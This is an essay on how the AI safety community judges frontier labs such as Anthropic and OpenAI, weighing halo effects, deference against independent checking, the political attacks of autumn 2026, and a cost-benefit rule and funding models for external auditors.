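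This is one person's account of what other people believe, in a study about something else. Two other interviewees also doubted the rigour or neutrality of industry research. Bo and colleagues note that industry papers tend to get more citations than university papers. That fits the complaint, but companies have data and models that academics can't get, and their papers may deserve the attention. About 71% of those surveyed worked in universities and few worked in industry, so we can't tell from the study how common the belief is. One student who works on technical safety saw the opposite prejudice, with AI safety researchers assuming that much of the good work has not come from traditional academia. If the student is right, the labs gain credibility partly because people discount academic work.

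Outside review could correct an inflated reputation, but much safety research gets little of it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine learning venues. According to Transformer, they usually answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Many of them publish instead on the Alignment Forum, which requires new members to have won significant trust from existing ones, even if they do alignment research for a living.

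There are decent reasons to skip peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in frontier AI. Peer review in computer science has also become so bad that some reviewers hand the work to ChatGPT. A paper that skipped it may be sound. But if only colleagues who share a group's assumptions read its work closely, their approval is weaker evidence of its quality than a sceptic's would be. MIRI learned this in 2016, when outside professors reviewed its papers.

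### Was the conduct simply better?

A much simpler explanation for Anthropic's good reputation is that it has behaved better than its competitors. Brangus and Samin, two of its harshest critics, both think the other leading labs are worse. Anthropic introduced biological safeguards before it was sure it needed them, and it gave METR enough access that METR could contradict it in public.

Someone who infers one good quality from another may also be right, because good qualities sometimes do go together, which psychologists call true halo. In the experiment in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the qualities shown were linked to very different degrees. Large differences in the real links produced only small differences in the ratings, and people overestimated the links only when they were weak. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions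 and MMI ratings*, a pilot study, notes that an overall impression can even improve specific judgements if it is a valid preview of them.

It therefore matters whether competence, honesty and reliability go together in AI organisations. OpenAI is a discouraging example, since it did brilliant research while making departing staff sign away their right to criticise it. Anthropic is a mixed example, since it kept its promise on biological safeguards but withdrew its promise to pause. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

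Anthropic's better conduct also does more to explain why people rank it above OpenAI than why some trusted it as much as they did. That conduct is a good reason to prefer Anthropic, but it was never much reason to believe that Anthropic would stop training while OpenAI carried on. People who relied on that promise in 2023 could be right about the ranking and still expect too much of Anthropic.

If opinion of these organisations had been unbiased, later discoveries should have been better than expected about as often as worse. Most of the big surprises were worse, including OpenAI's missing computing power, both companies' non-disparagement agreements and the end of Anthropic's pause. But journalists and critics look for bad news, and people rarely leak memos to show that a company kept its word. A fair test would need evidence that doesn't depend on what journalists and critics find.

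| Observation | If the good opinion is earned | If it runs ahead of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Readers grade the same safety document under different companies' names | Grades follow the text | Grades follow the name |
| People with access to a lab give their opinions both signed and anonymously | The two match | The anonymous ones are harsher |
| Admirers list the evidence behind their opinion | Many separate observations | The same few, or one another's opinions |
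| A lab breaks one kind of promise | Trust falls most for that kind | Trust hardly moves, or collapses altogether |
| Admirers and sceptics forecast a lab's next decisions | Admirers do at least as well | Admirers expect too much |

The first test would be a version of Nisbett and Wilson's experiment that uses a policy instead of a lecturer, with readers shown the same policy under different companies' names. A company's record is a legitimate reason to believe or doubt a vague promise, so readers who gave Anthropic more credit than xAI for the same words wouldn't necessarily be biased. The test should therefore use questions whose answers depend only on the text, such as whether the policy lets the company drop a safeguard when a competitor does. If readers' answers still changed with the name, that would be a halo effect.

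Rethink Priorities' survey after the collapse of FTX offers a little evidence on the fourth. Effective altruists blamed their leaders more than their organisations, so they were at least distinguishing between the two, whether or not they were right to blame the leaders more.

The forecasts would be the easiest to arrange. Before METR publishes each review of an Anthropic risk report, the company's admirers and sceptics could write down how likely they think the review is to find that the company understated a risk. One review would prove very little, but several years of them should show which group judged the company more accurately.

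## The arguments for deferring and for checking

Several years of scored forecasts would show whose opinion of a lab deserves weight, but a graduate with a job offer from Anthropic may have to answer by the end of the month. She can adopt the view of people who know the company better, or look into it herself. Much of the advice she'll hear rests on a few general arguments that the community has debated since long before Anthropic existed.

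### Why better-informed people deserve weight

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that you should give your own view of a question no more weight than that of anyone else equally well placed to judge it. Suppose Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% confident. They are equally good at identifying trees, have told each other all their reasons, and still disagree. An outsider who knew only this would settle on 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because the right answer can't depend on which of them you are. If Adam then moves back towards 80% because the leaves look convincing to him, he counts that evidence twice, since his original 80% already reflected it.

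If people's errors are independent, the average of ten guesses has about a third of the typical error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. When other people know far more than you do, it makes sense to move almost all the way to their view, just as you would trust an atomic clock over a sundial.

Lewis expects people to reply that the experts are biased, and he asks them, "How are you better?" An amateur who shows that economists have political biases may have the same biases and know less economics. Similarly, a critic who points out that Anthropic's staff own shares gives us a reason to trust the staff less, but not yet a reason to trust the critic.

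This is a strong argument for believing a lab's researchers about what their newest model can do. It is a weaker argument for believing them about how the company will behave, because they may not be the relevant experts. Lewis gives the example of asking in the early 1940s whether a vastly more powerful bomb was possible, when specialists in explosives would probably have said no and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Whether a company will delay a profitable product depends on how its executives act under pressure, which a corporate lawyer may be able to predict as well as an engineer can. Lewis also advises having little confidence in any answer when the experts disagree, and people who have worked at the frontier labs disagree a great deal about them.

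Insiders' knowledge also helps outsiders only if insiders can share it. OpenAI's former staff knew about the exit agreements for years and couldn't mention them. Mowshowitz notes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the people who give interviews about extinction risk tend to be former lab employees. He says cultural pressure, and sometimes a lack of permission, discourages current employees from talking, especially at Anthropic. If he is right, someone who defers to "insiders" is often deferring to those who feel free to speak.

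### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky argued the opposite side of this dispute in a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria*. The first chapter, *Inadequacy and modesty*, is about when you should think you may be able to do something unusually well. Yudkowsky says this depends on the system you hope to beat. Some systems reward people for things other than being right, so an amateur can sometimes notice what the professionals have missed. A reader commenting on another part of the book, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, understood the advice as asking case by case why experts might have overlooked an idea, and avoiding general maxims about how much to trust them. The reader agreed but found this fairly obvious.

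Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that modesty makes people throw away evidence about themselves. Every crackpot believes that he reasons unusually well, so a modest person gives no weight to having the same belief. Yudkowsky compares this to dreaming. If a third of the moments when people think they are awake were really dreams, someone who considered only that statistic would be 67% sure of being awake. But a person who is awake has much better evidence than the statistic, even though a dreamer might claim to have it too. Similarly, someone who has compared every version of Anthropic's scaling policy line by line should rate her opinion above that of the average person who feels well informed.

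Yudkowsky also asks why modest people don't believe in God when most of humanity does. Lewis, answering a similar challenge, gives God a probability of 10%. He mostly discounts the popularity of the belief because believers didn't reach it independently, and he gives more weight to well-informed people, who tend to be atheists. This is consistent, but deciding whose beliefs count takes a lot of personal judgement, and Lewis admits that it begins to resemble judging the question directly.

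In practice the two men disagree less than this suggests. Yudkowsky once spent about two months preparing a lesson that his colleague Anna Salamon thought they should improvise. The lesson failed, and afterwards he was reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. He also warns in *Living in an inadequate world* that sloppy critics will "detect inadequacy every time" they look for it. When Lewis posted his essay on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, one reader who welcomed it worried that people would think Yudkowsky was attacking only this strong version of modesty.

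The cases in the earlier sections can't show whether deferring or checking is right, because most are known for something that went wrong. Hoffman's suspicion of OpenAI in 2017 looks justified now, but people tend to forget suspicions that turned out to be unfounded. Lewis thinks even the best contrarians are wrong more often than right, though they do better than chance.

### Time, unfair criticism and access

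Even someone who sides with Yudkowsky has to find the time to check. Shlegeris made this point about Anthropic's own staff, and it applies even more to a donor who supports ten organisations. Omega spent at least 50 hours on Redwood and still made mistakes. METR needed 11 weeks and a great deal of internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

But many useful checks are much smaller. In July 2023 anyone with a contact at OpenAI could have emailed them to ask how much of the promised 20% of computing power the Superalignment team would get in its first year. A vague answer, or none, would have been a warning.

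Unfair criticism is a more serious worry. A small organisation can lose recruits and donors over a charge it has no way to answer. Conjecture might have lost some this way when Omega criticised it using confidential sources. Ngo's demand that critics name a standard and show that the organisation breached it would prevent much of this, but a critic can still name a fair standard and get the facts wrong.

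Critics may also lose access. METR's investigators worried about this when they reported on OpenAI's agents. Anthropic has so far given METR more access after METR criticised one of its risk reports. But this is only one company, and a lab that was really afraid of criticism would never have given METR access.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Some people in the community have a political reason to keep criticism private, since their opponents will use it. In September 2026 Amodei and the heads of other labs called for slower AI development, and the Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, described groups linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

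Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, obtained a memo that was circulating in the White House. Its author accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families" and called the ties between the Amodeis and Karnofsky "The Anthropic knot". (A Trump political adviser who doesn't work for the White House wrote it, although AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls it a White House memo.)

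Others criticised the evaluators. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges that effective altruists used the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation in a premeditated campaign. It criticises METR and Redwood, which investigated the attack, by citing their donors, their staff's accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a marriage and a past romance, but it doesn't identify any errors in their report. Its best evidence of planning is that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online. That is evidence that somebody arranged the publicity, but not that anybody exaggerated the danger. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* dismisses outside evaluators in general as members of the "San Francisco AI safety gang".

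You can see why someone would want to keep quiet in these conditions. If Congress is deciding whether AI companies will face any rules, a frank post about METR's conflicts of interest could do more harm when quoted in a hostile speech than good on a forum. Even honest disclosure has a downside. Open Philanthropy published its reasons for its grant to OpenAI and its ties to the lab's staff, and nine years later Scribner listed the grant as an example of the movement's influence on AI.

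But the attackers have made little use of the community's detailed criticism of itself. They mostly cite marriages, donations and old jobs, which would be hard to hide. They also often bring up FTX. Curi and Caputo note that the memo's author made sure to mention Bankman-Fried. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, uses him as an example of how talk of saving humanity can mask self-interest. The community gave its opponents this example by embracing Bankman-Fried, which did far more damage than any critic's post about him. If its leaders had kept more distance after the warnings of 2018, Sankar would have had a weaker case.

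It is also unclear whether the attacks worked. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that opposition to AI seems to have grown since they began, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The hacking incidents and Coxon's resignation probably did more to cause this than anything Sacks said. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the attention was a chance to be more open because people were now curious. His role requires him to be optimistic, but secrecy would confirm what the movement's enemies already say about it.

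### Why check organisations you like?

The most obvious reason for checking is the harm a mistake could do. A donor who misjudges an ordinary charity wastes a donation, but if a lab is wrong that its model is under control, people who never decided to trust the lab could die. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, compares AI with aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Nobody has the data to set such a number for AI, but the paper argues that people should demand more evidence the worse and less reversible a failure would be.

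Insiders also have interests, of which money is the easiest to see. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders because it competes for funding and recognition, and that novices will find this very hard to detect. This could apply to safety nonprofits as much as to labs.

Friends' errors are also correlated, which undermines Lewis's arithmetic about the crowd. Suppose half of the variance in each person's error about Anthropic comes from a shared source, such as the same few acquaintances at the company. Averaging can remove only the other half. The average of a hundred people's views will then have about 71% of one person's typical error, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

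Deference increases this correlation. To show how, Lewis adds a third person, Charlie, who would put the chance of an oak at 40% if he judged alone. The average of the three independent views is 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% out of respect for Adam, Charlie will average 80%, 60% and 40%, and get 60%, because Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times. Lewis recommends that people keep two numbers, their credence "by my lights" and their credence "all things considered", and that they usually publish the first and act on the second.

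Deferring usually benefits the individual, so it takes discipline not to. A commenter on the forum version of Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* built a model in which each person maximises their own accuracy by deferring completely, until the group is about 78% deferent. By then the group has lost much of the independent information that made it worth deferring to. The commenter stressed that this result depends on the model's assumptions. Lewis accepts the general problem and says nobody would discover anything new if everyone deferred. His modesty is compatible with a lot of checking, as long as the checkers remember that they are probably wrong.

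The last reason for checking is that people behave differently when they expect someone to look. The Gujarat plants polluted less once their auditors had reason to be honest. In most of the AI cases, companies changed after exposure. OpenAI released most of its former staff from their agreements within weeks of Piper's first report, and Anthropic clarified its scaling policy after readers complained about the wording. McCandlish says Anthropic was dropping its own agreements before Habryka disclosed them, which, if true, would be a better example of a company acting in advance.

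Scrutiny could also make companies promise less. Anthropic says the goals in its safety roadmap are "not hard commitments", so missing one would not break a promise. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose those words to avoid criticism. But if critics attack every broken promise and ignore companies that never made one, they give all companies a reason to be vague.

### Goldman's five tests at a frontier lab

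Someone who decides to check still has to know what to look at. The table applies Goldman's five kinds of evidence to a frontier lab.

| Evidence | What an outsider can see | How useful it is |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Policies, risk reports and replies to critics | Fairly, except where the company has removed the key evidence |
| Agreement from others | Endorsements, open letters, staff who defend the company | Rarely, because so many of them share sources and friends |
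| Appraisals by qualified people | METR's reviews, the AI Safety Index, researchers' reputations | Good on competence, weaker on what the company will do under pressure |
| Interests | Shares, pledges, marriages, funding | Easy to use, but nearly everyone well informed has some |
| Track record | Promises that have fallen due | The best of the five, though slow |

The first test is useful even to a novice who can't judge technical premises. Goldman points out that she can still notice when one side keeps answering objections and the other doesn't. Readers needed no knowledge of AI to see that Anthropic's first reply to Lovely about ASL-4 didn't fully answer him. Goldman adds that speed and polish are poor guides because a good debater can fake them. This caution applies to frontier labs, which can afford to hire good debaters.

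Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. How easily a novice can check a lab's record depends on how the lab worded its promises. Lovely could check Anthropic's ASL-4 promise by reading the company's website, while Kahn needed six confidential sources to check OpenAI's 20% compute promise. Outsiders should therefore press labs for promises with a deadline and a publicly visible result.

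### When is a check worth its cost?

Nobody can check everything, so it helps to write down what a check has to achieve. Let *p* be the chance that an organisation has a serious fault, *d* the chance that a check would find it, and *L* the loss that finding it would avoid. Let *C* be the cost of the check, *f* the chance that it would wrongly accuse a sound organisation, and *H* the harm of doing so. The check is worth making if:

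*p · d · L > C + (1 − p) · f · H*

In an illustrative case, there is a 5% chance of a serious fault, and a check has a 30% chance of finding it and avoiding a loss of 1,000 units. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 15 units. If there is no serious fault, the check has a 2% chance of leading to a false accusation, which would do 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9 units. The check is worth making if it uses resources worth less than 15 − 1.9 = 13.1 units.

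| What changes | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| *p* falls to 1% | 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| *p* rises to 20% | 60 | 1.6 | 58.4 |
| *d* falls to 5% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| *d* rises to 60% | 30 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| *f* rises to 10% | 15 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| *f* rises to 20% | 15 | 19 | Less than nothing |

The fourth row could describe an outsider with only public documents, and the first an evaluator with access to internal records. That access raises the value of the check from 0.6 units to 13.1, so a lab that decides who can see its records also determines how useful most checks are.

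Careless accusations can make a check harmful even when it takes no effort. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens once *f*, the chance of a false accusation, passes about 16%. Habryka had seen Anthropic's severance agreements, so there was almost no chance that he would falsely accuse the company of having them. Readers of Omega's accusation about Conjecture's investors had no way to estimate the chance of a false accusation.

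Much of the disagreement over Anthropic is about *H*. Someone who thinks the world is far safer with Anthropic in the lead might put the harm of wrongly crippling it at 1,000 units, as high as the loss from missing a real fault. The expected harm then rises to 19 units, and the check isn't worth making unless the checker can get *f* below about 1.6%. Someone who thinks Anthropic is no better than its rivals will put *H* much lower and want many more investigations. Neither can win the argument by saying that the stakes are high, because that can raise both *L* and *H*.

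An extremely large *L* would also justify almost any check, however unlikely it was to find anything. Karnofsky rejected this kind of reasoning from the Singularity Institute's supporters in 2012, and critics of the labs shouldn't rely on it either. The rule works better for deciding which of several checks to make first. Asking Bankman-Fried about FTX's board, for example, would have taken an hour and carried almost no risk of a false accusation.

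The rule leaves out deterrence, which can matter more than detection. Suppose the prospect of a check reduces the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 4%. That alone saves 10 units, and the check's maximum value rises from 13.1 to about 20 units.

The estimate also has to be adjusted for a second check. If the first check finds nothing, a second team that is equally good and independent would still catch 30% of the faults the first missed, so its work is worth up to about 8.6 units. A second team with exactly the same blind spots would find nothing new, but could still accuse somebody falsely.

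### Paying a few people to check

Most people could avoid these calculations if a few trustworthy people did the checking and everyone else deferred to them, as most of us do with bridges and medicines. This would resolve the complaint about time and, if the checkers have no ties to the labs or their donors, much of the complaint about interests.

The field does little independent checking of its own research. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but even with a generous allowance for chance, the true share of papers with independent verification would be below 28%.

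Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, with stricter requirements when more depends on a claim. Researchers with an early idea would only need to label it as conjecture, keep a simple list of uncertainties and declare their conflicts of interest. If they claimed that a method reduces catastrophic risk, someone independent would have to replicate the work or try to break it. A claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight principles. An organisation would also have to disclose any access to models, data or computing that an outside team couldn't get.

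The code's rules on secrecy would help with cases like METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. Researchers could publish everything, redact parts, show sensitive material to vetted outsiders, or delay publication. A committee that included someone unconnected with the study would have to approve any restriction, record its reasons, and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. Its members would sign a public log, and anyone could appeal to a second committee, where at least half the members had not served on the first. Under these rules, named people would have had to defend each redaction in the METR assessment, and a second team might have read the evidence.

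The code covers research claims, so it wouldn't have exposed OpenAI's exit agreements or tested Anthropic's lobbying against its public statements. Someone has to check conduct separately, and that needs lawyers and reporters more than machine learning researchers. Navaie also suggests choosing some claims for verification by lottery. A lottery could work for conduct too, because a company that doesn't know which promise an investigator will examine has a reason to keep them all.

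All this costs money, and every likely payer has a drawback.

- A lab that pays its own checker can replace one who is too critical, as the polluting plants in Gujarat could.
- Coefficient Giving and Anthropic's shareholders could easily afford it, but they have ties to the organisations that most need checking.
- Governments don't depend on donors, but an administration that calls AI risk a hoax might neglect the work or use it to punish companies it dislikes.
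- Members of the community could pay for some of it themselves. If 2,000 people gave $500 a year, the resulting $1 million would support a few investigators of public conduct, though nothing on METR's scale.

The best way to fund expensive checks inside the labs is probably a compulsory levy on every frontier developer, paid into a common pool, with an independent body choosing the checkers. Until a law creates such a levy, a checker could refuse to take more than, say, a quarter of its budget from any one source, so that it could survive losing an angry donor.

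Finding checkers without conflicts of interest will be hard, because people usually learn how frontier models work by building them. The Free Press Journal reports that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in 2026. Someone with that background is valuable to an evaluator but is also likely to have friends at the lab. A sensible rule would require checkers to sell any shares in the labs and agree not to work for one for a couple of years after they finish checking. At least one team should come from entirely outside the community, because it would be less likely to share the community's blind spots and its members would be less likely to have the kind of forum accounts The Stanford Review has written about.

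Deferring to checkers brings back Hardwig's problem of depending on a second expert to assess the first. But checkers are easier to judge than labs because they make narrow claims that later evidence often tests, as it tested METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report. If two teams write down their verdicts before seeing each other's, readers can also see how often they independently agree.

The graduate could then rely on the checkers to tell her whether Anthropic's risk reports are accurate and whether the company has kept its promises. She would still have to decide for herself whether a company that passes both tests should be building the technology.
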